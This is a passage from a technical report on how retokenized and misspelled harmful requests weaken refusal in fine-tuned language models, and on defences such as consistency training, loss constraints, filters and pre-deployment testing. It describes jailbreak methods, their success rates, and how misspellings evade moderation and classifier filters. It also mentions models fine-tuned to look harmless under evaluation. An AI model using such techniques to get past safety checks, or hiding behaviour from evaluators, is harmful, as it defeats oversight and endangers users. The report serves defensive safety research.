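Further fine-tuning can repair most of a small model's refusal of retokenized requests. Wolf and colleagues cut the retokenization search's success rate on OLMo-2-7B from 40% to 2% by training the model to treat every tokenization of a prompt as it treats the canonical one. Repairs for misspelled requests have worked less well. Other methods are meant to preserve refusal while a model learns a new task, but their published tests don't include retokenized or misspelled requests.

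### How consistency training works

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. Researchers first used it on versions that differ in wording, for example to stop a model from agreeing with whatever opinion the user states. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends it to several more attacks, including ones in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Wolf and colleagues apply it to versions that have the same text but different tokens, so there is no good reason for the responses to differ.

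The method uses two copies of the safety-tuned model. The "reference" stays frozen, and the "student" learns from it.

1. The reference reads a prompt in its canonical tokenization and writes an answer of up to 128 tokens.
2. The student reads the same prompt in its canonical tokenization and in eight random retokenizations, each followed by the reference's answer.
3. At every position in the answer, the loss compares the student's next-token probabilities with the reference's.
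4. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference.

For one retokenization, the difference is the KL divergence summed over the answer's tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

D = Σⱼ Σᵥ p_ref(v | canonical prompt, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) × log [ p_ref(v | canonical prompt, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) / p_student(v | retokenized prompt, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ]

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the reference assigns a 95% probability to an opening that refuses and 5% to one that complies, while the student, given unusual tokens, assigns them 40% and 60%. That position adds 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) ≈ 0.70 to the loss. Its contribution falls to zero when the student also assigns 95% and 5%.

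Nobody has to write refusals for this training, because the reference model already refuses plainly written harmful requests and the student learns to do the same when the tokens are unusual. To save computation, Wolf and colleagues update the student only on the canonical version and the two retokenizations with the largest loss. Using all eight made no detectable difference to the results.

Another version of the method compares activations instead of outputs. It takes the activations at the last position of the prompt, before any answer begins, and measures

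‖h_student(retokenized) − h_ref(canonical)‖² / ‖h_ref(canonical)‖²

averaged over all layers. Dividing by the reference's size stops the later layers, where activations are larger, from dominating the loss.

### How well does it work?

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on the mixture of AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions described earlier, then ran the retokenization search against each resulting model. They also measured how often each model refuses the 250 safe questions in XSTest, which look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

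| Training | Attack success, greedy | Attack success, sampled | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 45.8% | 6.5% |
| Consistency, outputs | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, activations | 3.8% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| SFT on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 6.2% | 23.5% |

The last row is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with retokenized prompts. The model is trained to give Alpaca's answers to the harmless instructions and the original model's refusals to the harmful ones.

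These reductions are far too large to be chance, and they held across three training seeds. Greedy attack success stayed between 1% and 3% for the output version and between 1% and 8% for the activation version. The output version also reduced attack success from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% on gemma-3-4b.

But the test requests come from the same collection as the harmful training requests, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. Wolf and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.2-3B with requests from another collection, WildJailbreak. With sampled answers, the output version cut the attack success rate from 39.4% to 2.2% on AdvBench, but only from 32.4% to 16.1% on WildJailbreak. An activation version that also compares positions along the answer cut the WildJailbreak rate to 9.5%.

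The output version works better with more varied training prompts, but not with more tokenizations of the same prompts. When Wolf and colleagues kept only an eighth of the prompts, attack success on AdvBench rose from 2.2% to 6.0%. Adding enough retokenizations to restore the dataset to its original size raised attack success further, to 20.6%, and lowered the model's score on GSM8K maths problems by 26 points. For the activation version that covers the answer, attack success on AdvBench stayed below 3% in all these conditions.

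### What does the training data need to contain?

The training works well only if the retokenized prompts include harmful ones and the retokenization is deep. The table gives greedy attack success on OLMo-2-7B, which was 40.0% before this training. "Length" is the average number of tokens in a retokenized prompt divided by the number in its canonical tokenization.

| Retokenized prompts | Method | Length | Attack success |
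|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | SFT | 1.30 | 41.0% |
| Harmless only | SFT | 3.10 | 33.0% |
| Harmless only | Consistency, outputs | 3.62 | 31.5% |
| Harmless and harmful | Consistency, outputs | 1.28 | 16.5% |
| Harmless and harmful | SFT with LoRA | 2.24 | 20.0% |
| Harmless and harmful | SFT with LoRA | 3.19 | 12.0% |
| Harmless and harmful | SFT | 3.62 | 2.0% |
| Harmless and harmful | Consistency, outputs | 3.62 | 2.0% |

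Depth probably matters because the attack uses heavily fragmented text. In an earlier run, the sequences Wolf and colleagues found by search were about 2.7 times the canonical length. If a model is trained only on prompts 1.28 times the canonical length, its training data includes little that resembles those sequences.

Training a model to treat harmless prompts alike under every tokenization carries over only partly to harmful requests. On attacked requests, this consistency training removed about three quarters of the squared distance between the final-layer activations and their canonical values. But the refusal probe classified only 33.3% of those requests as harmful, compared with 31.7% in the original model. When the training mixture included harmful prompts, the figure rose to 92.1%.

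The distance between activations combines differences in every direction, but refusal may depend on only a few directions. Harmless prompts don't train the student to reproduce refusals, so training can align most of the activations without changing the part that triggers refusal. This may also be why the same model became worse at refusing misspelled requests, as described earlier.

The share of harmful prompts in the training set can be fairly small. With the activation version, attack success was 3.5% when only 10% of the training prompts were harmful, which is within the range across seeds. Harmless prompts are also needed, because a model trained on harmful prompts alone refused more than a third of ordinary instructions.

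### What does the protection cost?

Every method that Wolf and colleagues tried reduced performance on at least some ordinary tasks. They measured performance on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and IFEval (following precise instructions about the form of an answer). The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
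| OLMo-2-7B, self-distillation on canonical prompts | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, consistency, outputs | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, consistency, activations | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT on retokenized prompts | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, consistency, outputs | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, consistency, activations | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| gemma-3-4b, consistency, outputs | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
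| gemma-3-4b, consistency, activations | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

On OLMo, the output version degrades the model about as much as training it on its own answers without retokenization. Much of the degradation may therefore come from the extra training rather than the unusual tokens. SFT degrades the model considerably more, probably because Alpaca's unfamiliar answers cause forgetting.

The losses on the two smaller models are serious. A 22-point drop on IFEval would matter for any application that needs answers in a fixed format, and gemma is hardly usable after activation training because it produced degenerate text for 29% of the safe questions. Its low attack success (4.0%) is therefore little reason to use the method.

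Over-refusal also varies by model. The output version barely changed how often OLMo refused safe questions but raised Llama's rate from 6% to 19%. The 23.5% for SFT on OLMo came from one seed, and two others gave 9.2% and 11.0%. Wolf and colleagues detected refusals by looking for set phrases, which missed between 7% and 30% of refusals on misspelled prompts, depending on the model. Small differences in these rates are therefore unreliable.

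Protection against retokenization doesn't reliably extend to other attacks, and the output version made one of them work better on two models. BEAST, which adds a nonsense string to the request, had these greedy success rates:

| BEAST success | No training | Consistency, outputs | Consistency, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| gemma-3-4b | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
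| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |

The activation version lowers the attack success rate on all three models, but 41% of gemma's answers under this attack were degenerate. Before Wolf and colleagues reclassified those answers as safe, the attack success rate on gemma was 64.0% by the judge's labels. Part of the apparent protection therefore comes from gemma no longer working properly.

Consistency training did help when an attacker combined retokenization with a jailbreak wrapper. On OLMo, the attack's success rate fell from 68.0% to 23.7% with the output version and to 12.0% with the activation version. With the output version, the wrapper itself accounted for most of the remaining success, since it succeeded on 16% of requests without retokenization.

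### Why not retokenize the answers too?

All the training described so far leaves the answers in canonical form. StochasTok splits the answers at random as well. Wolf and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that random tokenization of the text a model learns to write raises the lowest loss it can reach:

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(· | X))] + E[KL(q(· | X) ‖ P(· | X))]

Here X is the text of an answer, T is the token sequence that represents it, q is the random process that chooses the sequence, and P gives the model's probabilities. The first term on the right is the loss for predicting the text. The second, the entropy H, measures how unpredictable the token sequence is once the text is known. The third measures how far the model's probabilities for token sequences of that text differ from q's, and is zero when they match.

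In the toy vocabulary from the start of the report, "revolution" has nine tokenizations. If the training data use each equally often, H is ln 9, or about 2.2. Even a model that puts all its probability on "revolution" as the next word can't get its loss below that, because the prompt doesn't determine which of the nine sequences comes next. If the answer is always tokenized canonically, H is zero. Retokenizing only the prompt also adds no such penalty, for the reason given in the discussion of Proposition 2.

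To minimise the third term, the model has to produce unusual tokenizations as often as they appear in the training data. Wolf and colleagues saw this when they trained OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok at different splitting rates (the number of attempted splits per canonical token).

| Splitting rate | Attack success, greedy | Unusual tokens in the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
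| 0.3 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 5.5 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

Training on heavily split text protects almost as well as consistency training, but the model then splits its own answers into small, unusual tokens. These answers still decode to normal text but can need more tokens, making them slower and more expensive to generate. When training retokenized only the prompts, unusual tokens made up less than 0.1% of the output.

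Steger and colleagues also studied this kind of random splitting, but to keep a model's answers correct when its input has unusual tokens. Random retokenization reduced the accuracy of a canonically trained 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 10,000 questions about the letters in words, with each question in ten random tokenizations. Even one split for every ten tokens made accuracy fall much less on unusual tokens, without reducing it on canonical text.

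That rate is much too low to protect refusal. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the search still succeeded 37.0% of the time after training with StochasTok at one split per ten tokens. The results could differ because Steger and colleagues measured this improvement on random tokenizations, while the search looks for the worst one. When Steger and colleagues did search for damaging tokenizations, models trained with StochasTok did significantly worse than models trained on tokenizations drawn more evenly from all the possibilities.

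Steger and colleagues also tried changing the prompt without changing the weights. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples, with their text split at random, before each question. On the letter questions, accuracy with heavily split input rose from 72.3% to 80.7%, but on most other datasets it improved only slightly. None of their tests measures refusal.

### Why have repairs for misspelled requests worked less well?

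Li and colleagues trained 55 models with different settings, trying to make the five model families they had attacked resist requests with fragmented danger words. On the three families where they could rule out the size of the training pool as an explanation, no direct preference optimization (DPO) setting reliably closed the gap across random seeds and pools of examples.

Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attack in three of the five model families, but those models also refused more harmless prompts, which Li and colleagues call global collapse. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate alone can't distinguish global collapse from a real repair. Li and colleagues propose a paired test, Conv-Benign, that can.

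Aswal and Jaiswal had partial success with respelled Hindi-English prompts. As described earlier, they retrained Llama-3-8B's later layers, using a method that resembles consistency training: the model learns to match its behaviour on the English version of a prompt when it sees the respelled version. They combined two losses, one that compares output probabilities and one that compares the direction of the activations, and also tested each separately.

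| Loss | Attack success | Relevance of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 46% | 94% |
| Activations only | 40% | 42% |
| Outputs only | 19% | 86% |
| Both | 22% | 91% |

Matching the outputs accounts for nearly all of the restored refusal. Matching the activations made the harmfulness probe accurate again but hardly restored refusal, and it made more than half of the answers irrelevant. So a probe can detect a repaired signal in a model that still answers harmful requests.

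The activation version worked much better for Wolf and colleagues than for Aswal and Jaiswal, possibly because Wolf and colleagues matched activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model generates its first word. Aswal and Jaiswal appear to have averaged over the whole prompt, so their loss could fall without much change at that position.

The relevance score excludes refusals, so it doesn't measure whether the repaired model had started to refuse harmless misspelled questions. The repair could therefore be less selective than the 22% success and 91% relevance figures suggest.

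Several differences could explain why these repairs did worse than the repair for retokenized requests:

- **The alteration.** A program can produce any number of retokenizations of a prompt, all with exactly the same text. Misspellings change the text, and there are far more ways to misspell a word than any training set can cover. Even after consistency training, as described earlier, OLMo-2-7B remained vulnerable to misspellings chosen by search.
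- **The test requests.** Aswal and Jaiswal tested their repair on their automatically rewritten prompts, some of which have cruder misspellings than the hand-written ones. Wolf and colleagues tested mostly on requests similar to the training ones. On WildJailbreak, their output version halved attack success on Llama-3.2-3B, which is about as much as Aswal and Jaiswal achieved.
- **The harmless examples.** If all the fragmented prompts in a training set are harmful, refusing anything fragmented fits the data perfectly. Wolf and colleagues retokenized harmless prompts too, so unusual tokens alone didn't predict a refusal. This could explain the collapse that Li and colleagues saw, but only if their training data had too few harmless fragmented prompts.

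Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to their training recipe, LoRA at rank 16. That rank doesn't by itself prevent a selective repair, at least for retokenization. Wolf and colleagues also used LoRA at rank 16, and attack success was 12.0% after training on deeply retokenized prompts, compared with 49.0% after the same training on canonical prompts. The two models refused almost the same share of safe questions (9.0% and 8.6%).

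### Can a model learn a new task without losing refusal?

The methods above add safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data may prefer to change that fine-tuning so that it does less damage to refusal.

To counter shallow alignment, Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a loss that protects the first few tokens of an answer. It multiplies the ordinary training signal for each answer token by

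w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that token, p is the current one, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start of training p equals p₀, so w is 1 and the token trains normally. As p rises above p₀, w shrinks and the token has less and less influence.

They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 1% to 10%. If it is the third token of the answer, w is 2/(1 + 10²), or about 0.02, so further training barely changes that probability. If it is the thirtieth token, w is still 0.89.

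The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of plain requests before fine-tuning. The task scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Harmful answers, standard → constrained | Task score, standard → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
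| Maths problems | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

The constraint prevents most of the damage on the first two tasks with very little loss in performance. On maths, where there was little damage to prevent, it lowers performance by about 4 points.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular tokens instead of particular positions. Their method, PACT, starts by finding the tokens that safety training made more likely. For each token *v*, they compute

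d(v) = average of [p_safe(v) − p_base(v)]

over every position in the safety-tuned model's answers to harmful requests. The tokens with the highest scores include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but". Making the top 50 more likely at every step cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the model's probabilities for those 50 tokens drift from the original model's, weighting higher-scoring tokens more. If the training data contain harmful examples, the original model's probabilities can be misleading, because the model is continuing an answer that has already started to comply. PACT therefore mixes in the probabilities that the original model produces when it is given the answer so far without the prompt.

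Wang and colleagues compared PACT with the constraint on the first few tokens by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to sort news stories by topic. They measured attack success with plain HarmBench requests.

| Fine-tuning | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful data | Task accuracy, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 7.0% | 83.2% |
| Standard SFT | 8.0% | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| First tokens constrained | 7.5% | 45.5% | 90.2% |
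| PACT | 6.0% | 13.5% | 88.6% |

PACT is clearly the best of these when a tenth of the data is harmful. The harmless column is much less informative, because standard SFT did almost no damage there. PACT's 2-point advantage over standard SFT could be chance, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. A harmless dataset that does weaken refusal, such as Dolly or Alpaca, would better test whether PACT helps with benign fine-tuning.

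Neither paper reports attacks with retokenized or misspelled requests. Both constraints act on answers to the task's own prompts in their canonical tokenization, so they might prevent fine-tuning from making tokenization attacks more successful, but they probably wouldn't remove the existing weakness. The closest evidence comes from OLMo-2-7B, which was self-distilled on canonical prompts, a method that also keeps a model close to its original behaviour. After this training, the retokenization search still succeeded on 32.5% of requests.

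Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried deeper safety training, which may be more promising. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then switches to a refusal. This training reduced the model's rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. It also reduced the success rate of the GCG attack, which adds nonsense strings to prompts, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests. A model that can recover after starting a harmful answer might also recover when unusual tokens keep it from opening with a refusal, but they didn't test that.

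Retokenizing the prompts in the task data is the only change to ordinary task fine-tuning that has been tested directly against a tokenization attack. In the Alpaca runs by Wolf and colleagues, described earlier, the search's success rate was at most 41% after training on retokenized prompts, compared with 50% after training on canonical ones. The method needs no harmful data and no second copy of the model. Because it changes the prompts and the constraints change the loss, a developer could use both together, although nobody appears to have tried this.

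## What should people who deploy fine-tuned models test and change?

Anyone who deploys a fine-tuned model should test the finished model on both plain and altered harmful requests. The original model's safety score doesn't reflect what fine-tuning changed, and testers who use only plain requests can miss a rise in vulnerability to tokenization attacks. For the altered requests, most services need to test only misspellings, because their users can't choose the tokens. Services that let users submit tokens can block retokenization fairly easily, but there is no equally dependable fix for misspellings.

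### Which attacks can users carry out?

| How people reach the model | Respelling | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window or text-only interface | Yes | No |
| Interface that accepts token identifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Published weights | Yes | Yes |

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it only through a chat window belongs in the first row, because its server tokenizes whatever users type. But some serving software also accepts token IDs, so the company should check that users can't submit them.

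The ten-point rise on OLMo-2-7B came from a retokenization attack, so it is direct evidence only for the other two rows. The risk to text-only services is harder to judge without a comparable test on misspelled requests.

A service that accepts token identifiers can convert them to text and tokenize it again. The tokenizer returns the canonical sequence, so the model never receives the attacker's version. This has little downside, although it prevents a few legitimate uses. Wolf and colleagues note that unusual tokenizations can improve accuracy on some word games that depend on individual letters.

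Randomly retokenizing prompts before the model reads them could be dangerous. Wolf and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal to do this as a defence against added nonsense strings. On a model like OLMo-2-7B, whose refusals sometimes fail under random retokenization, the defence might stop some attackers but help others.

Converting tokens back to text can't protect published weights, because anyone running the model can skip that step. Better resistance to retokenization would also do little to stop someone prepared to retrain the model, which is a more powerful attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In a smaller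 trial, training on just 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B's StrongREJECT score to 0.93.

### Why can the usual safety scores miss the problem?

Hossain and colleagues point out that developers often evaluate safety only on the original model. Even a score from an earlier fine-tuned version may not apply to the next one, since Cao and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change the result considerably. Developers therefore need to test the exact checkpoint they will deploy, and they should repeat the test after any retraining.

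Even on the right checkpoint, testing only plain requests can miss a vulnerability to retokenization. The LoRA control on OLMo-2-7B would have passed such a test despite becoming easier to attack this way.

According to *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), an attacker can fine-tune a model to look harmless under evaluation and become dangerous only under conditions the attacker knows. Benign fine-tuning involves no planted trigger, but a tester who never alters the requests could similarly miss a weakness to tokenization-based jailbreaks.

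### How should a company set up the test?

A company can measure the four attack success rates as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.
2. Make an altered copy of each one. Random character substitutions are a reasonable start, and services that pass users' tokens straight to the model should add random retokenizations.
3. Give both copies to the original and fine-tuned models, with the same system prompt, chat template and decoding settings.
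4. Do the same with harmless requests, plain and altered.
5. Score the answers with an automated judge, then read a sample of the flagged answers from each model.

The same random alterations can serve for both models, but an attack that searches for effective ones needs a new search against each.

The harmless requests show whether a model resists attacks only by refusing anything that looks odd. They should include both ordinary instructions and safe questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, because testing only ordinary instructions can miss a rise in refusals. When Wolf and colleagues tested their consistency-trained models on misspelled prompts, refusal of ordinary instructions hadn't changed, but refusal of safe XSTest questions had risen by 6.4 points.

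It also helps to score refusal and answer quality separately, since attacks can also succeed more often because a model has become better at reading altered text. StrongREJECT's scoring guide gives one mark for whether the model refused and others for how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues used these marks to compare two Qwen3 base models after malicious tampering. The smallest model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one (12% against 10%), but its overall score was lower (0.76 against 0.84) because its answers were worse.

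If attacks with altered requests succeed more often than before, the company can try a lower learning rate or one of the training remedies from the previous section, then test again. It should reserve some requests for the final test, because if it uses the same requests to choose the best of several versions, the chosen version will look safer on them than it is.

### How many requests does the test need?

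For a rise of *d* between two rates, the number of requests needed for each model is roughly

n = 7.85 × V / d²

Here 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Power is the chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. V measures how noisy the comparison is. If each model gets its own set of requests, then

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. For a rise from 40% to 50%, V is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385 requests per model.

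Testing both models on the same requests usually reduces this number. V is then the share of requests whose outcome changed in either direction, minus *d*².

| What the test should detect | V | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 40% to 50%, separate requests | 0.49 | 385 |
| Same rise, same requests, 30% change outcome | 0.29 | 228 |
| Same rise, same requests, 50% change outcome | 0.49 | 385 |
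| Amplification of 5 points, separate requests | 0.54 | about 1,690 |

The last row assumes that success on plain requests rises from 0% to 5% while success on altered requests rises from 40% to 50%. Amplification takes many more requests to measure because it is a smaller difference and combines the noise in four rates. AdvBench has only 520 requests, so few companies will be able to measure it well. They don't need it to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The success rate on altered requests after fine-tuning matters more for that decision, and comparing it with the rate before fine-tuning shows whether their own training made the model worse.

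A test with 200 separate requests per model has only about a 52% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 50%, so a company that found no significant change would have learned very little.

Sampling several answers to each request is an easy way to gain some precision. For the original OLMo-2-7B, the margin of error was 6.7 points with one greedy answer per request and 5.2 with eight sampled answers. Matching that improvement with greedy answers would take about 330 requests instead of 200. But extra samples can't replace a varied set of requests, because answers to the same request tend to be alike.

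### Does TamperBench already cover this?

TamperBench, a public toolkit that tampers with a model and scores the result, covers benign fine-tuning, but its listed safety tests don't include retokenized or misspelled requests. Its nine attacks include two benign ones, full fine-tuning and LoRA, each on 1,350 examples from BookCorpus, a collection of books.

Hossain and colleagues trained every model with 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and number of steps, then, for each benign attack, reported the most harmful result that met their limit on lost ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT across the two benign attacks. A company that made one ordinary run on the same data would probably see less damage. Other data could do more damage, though, because BookCorpus contains no instructions paired with answers, and such pairs weakened refusal most often in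 the runs by Cao and colleagues.

The limit on lost ability is worth copying. Without it, one search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B selected a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a damaged model may comply with a harmful request without giving useful help. Running an ordinary ability test alongside the safety test would reveal the damage.

The toolkit could support both kinds of altered request because it lets users add their own evaluations and runs on models whose weights the tester has. A tester who added altered copies of the StrongREJECT requests could measure all four rates with the toolkit's existing training code.

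### Do filters catch altered requests?

Many services run a separate filter on requests before they reach the model. Retokenizing a request has no effect on a filter that takes text as input, because the text is unchanged and the filter applies its own tokenizer, but misspelling words can defeat it.

Aswal and Jaiswal ran their 460 harmful prompts through OpenAI's moderation API, a service that flags harmful text. It flagged about 61% of the English versions but only 7.39% of the versions that mixed in Hindi and respelled sensitive words. As with the attack success rates, the Hindi may account for part of the change. OpenAI also retired an older generation of its moderation models in October 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page, so a company should test the current version on altered versions of its own requests.

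Another common defence blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 420 means the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 420 equally likely tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to compare the perplexity of harmful prompts with that of harmless ones in the same style.

| Average perplexity | Harmful | Harmless |
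|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 57.3 | 73.7 |
| English scenarios | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| Hindi-English with respelling | 419.8 | 440.2 |

The filter can easily distinguish respelled text from ordinary English, but not harmful text from harmless text. Blocking all messages with perplexity above 200, for example, would stop most of the attack prompts, but also many innocent messages from people who write that way. High perplexity might still be a useful reason to check a message more closely.

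Some filters resist small spelling changes much better than others. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) tested nine text classifiers, covering three tasks and three kinds of tokenizer: BPE; WordPiece, which takes the longest known piece from the left; and Unigram, which chooses the most probable way to split the whole word. The table shows the share of unwanted texts each classifier detected before and after the attack, calculated from the published detection and attack success rates.

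| Detected, before → after | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 62.2% → 60.9% | 58.8% → 51.8% | 35.6% → 35.6% |
| Spam | 98.1% → 93.9% | 99.2% → 20.9% | 99.8% → 99.8% |
| Toxic comments | 78.4% → 58.6% | 78.5% → 18.8% | 87.7% → 87.7% |

The attack never worked on the Unigram classifiers and badly weakened two of the three WordPiece ones. But a filter also needs to be good at detection. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) missed nearly two thirds of the samples without any attack, so the two classifiers it was compared with still caught more after being attacked.

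Each cell also has only one classifier, and the Unigram classifiers belong to different model families from the rest, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole difference. Schulz and colleagues mention that an earlier attack on Unigram tokenizers often garbled the text too much for the target model to follow. A Unigram filter is therefore a sensible choice against this threat, but it isn't immune to misspelling in general.

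Filtering the model's answers may work better than filtering the requests. If the model replies to a misspelled request in normal spelling, the filter receives the kind of text it was built for. In one of the small samples that Wolf and colleagues checked by hand, Llama Guard missed no harmful answers, though it flagged some harmless ones. A company that uses Llama Guard this way needs a different judge for its safety test, because otherwise the test will miss the same harmful answers as the filter.

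### Could spelling correction or activation monitors help?

Spelling correction would bring a misspelled request closer to the text that safety training covers, but Aswal and Jaiswal didn't test this defence. A corrector built for English typos may not recognise phonetic Hindi, it can damage names, drug names or computer code, and an attacker can look for misspellings it doesn't correct. A company can avoid some of the damage by correcting a copy of the request for the safety filter and passing the original to the model.

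Activation monitors use a probe to look for signs of a harmful request in the model's internal activations. Customers of a closed service can't add their own because they don't have access to those activations. How many harmful requests a probe misses depends heavily on which token it reads. Cao and colleagues found that in fine-tuned models with weakened refusal, a probe from the original model missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the last token of the chat template, but at most 3% at the last token of the request.

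Those were plain requests. The refusal probe that failed on most retokenized requests to OLMo-2-7B also read the template's last token, and the published results don't include a probe that reads the end of a retokenized request. Aswal and Jaiswal's probes detected harm in respelled prompts best in the early-middle layers. A monitor that reads those layers at the end of the request is therefore reasonable to try, but a company should test it on altered requests before relying on it.

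### What checks do providers run?

OpenAI tests each model that a customer fine-tunes on its platform in 13 safety categories, including violence, self-harm instructions and illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from being deployed. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes these checks and advises customers to run their own evaluations as well, but it doesn't mention misspelled requests.

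OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. A customer who finds after January that their model is vulnerable won't be able to fix it with more training on the platform, and will have to rely on filters or move to another model.

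Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes two checks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The first screens the training data. The second is an automated evaluation after training that simulates conversations with the new model. Customers can't change the thresholds, and the service stores only whether the model is deployable.

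The data screen offers little protection against the problem in this report because benign datasets contain nothing for it to flag. Evaluating the finished model is more useful because it can catch a general loss of refusal. But a pass or fail result only shows whether the model met a threshold. Customers who want to know whether fine-tuning made the model less safe have to run a separate before-and-after comparison.

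Companies that fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers don't get even these checks. Hossain and colleagues note that the original developer cannot enforce safeguards once other people modify and redistribute the weights.

### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, someone who modifies such a model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

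Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 examples of 200 tokens each would take

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², or roughly 40,000 times as much.

Even above the threshold, the Commission requires those who modify a model to document only their changes and the new training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, but a company that fine-tunes one of these models would rarely count as a provider. It may still have other duties under the Act if it builds the model into an AI system.

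The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The provider rules therefore leave most companies to decide whether to test a fine-tuned model on altered requests.
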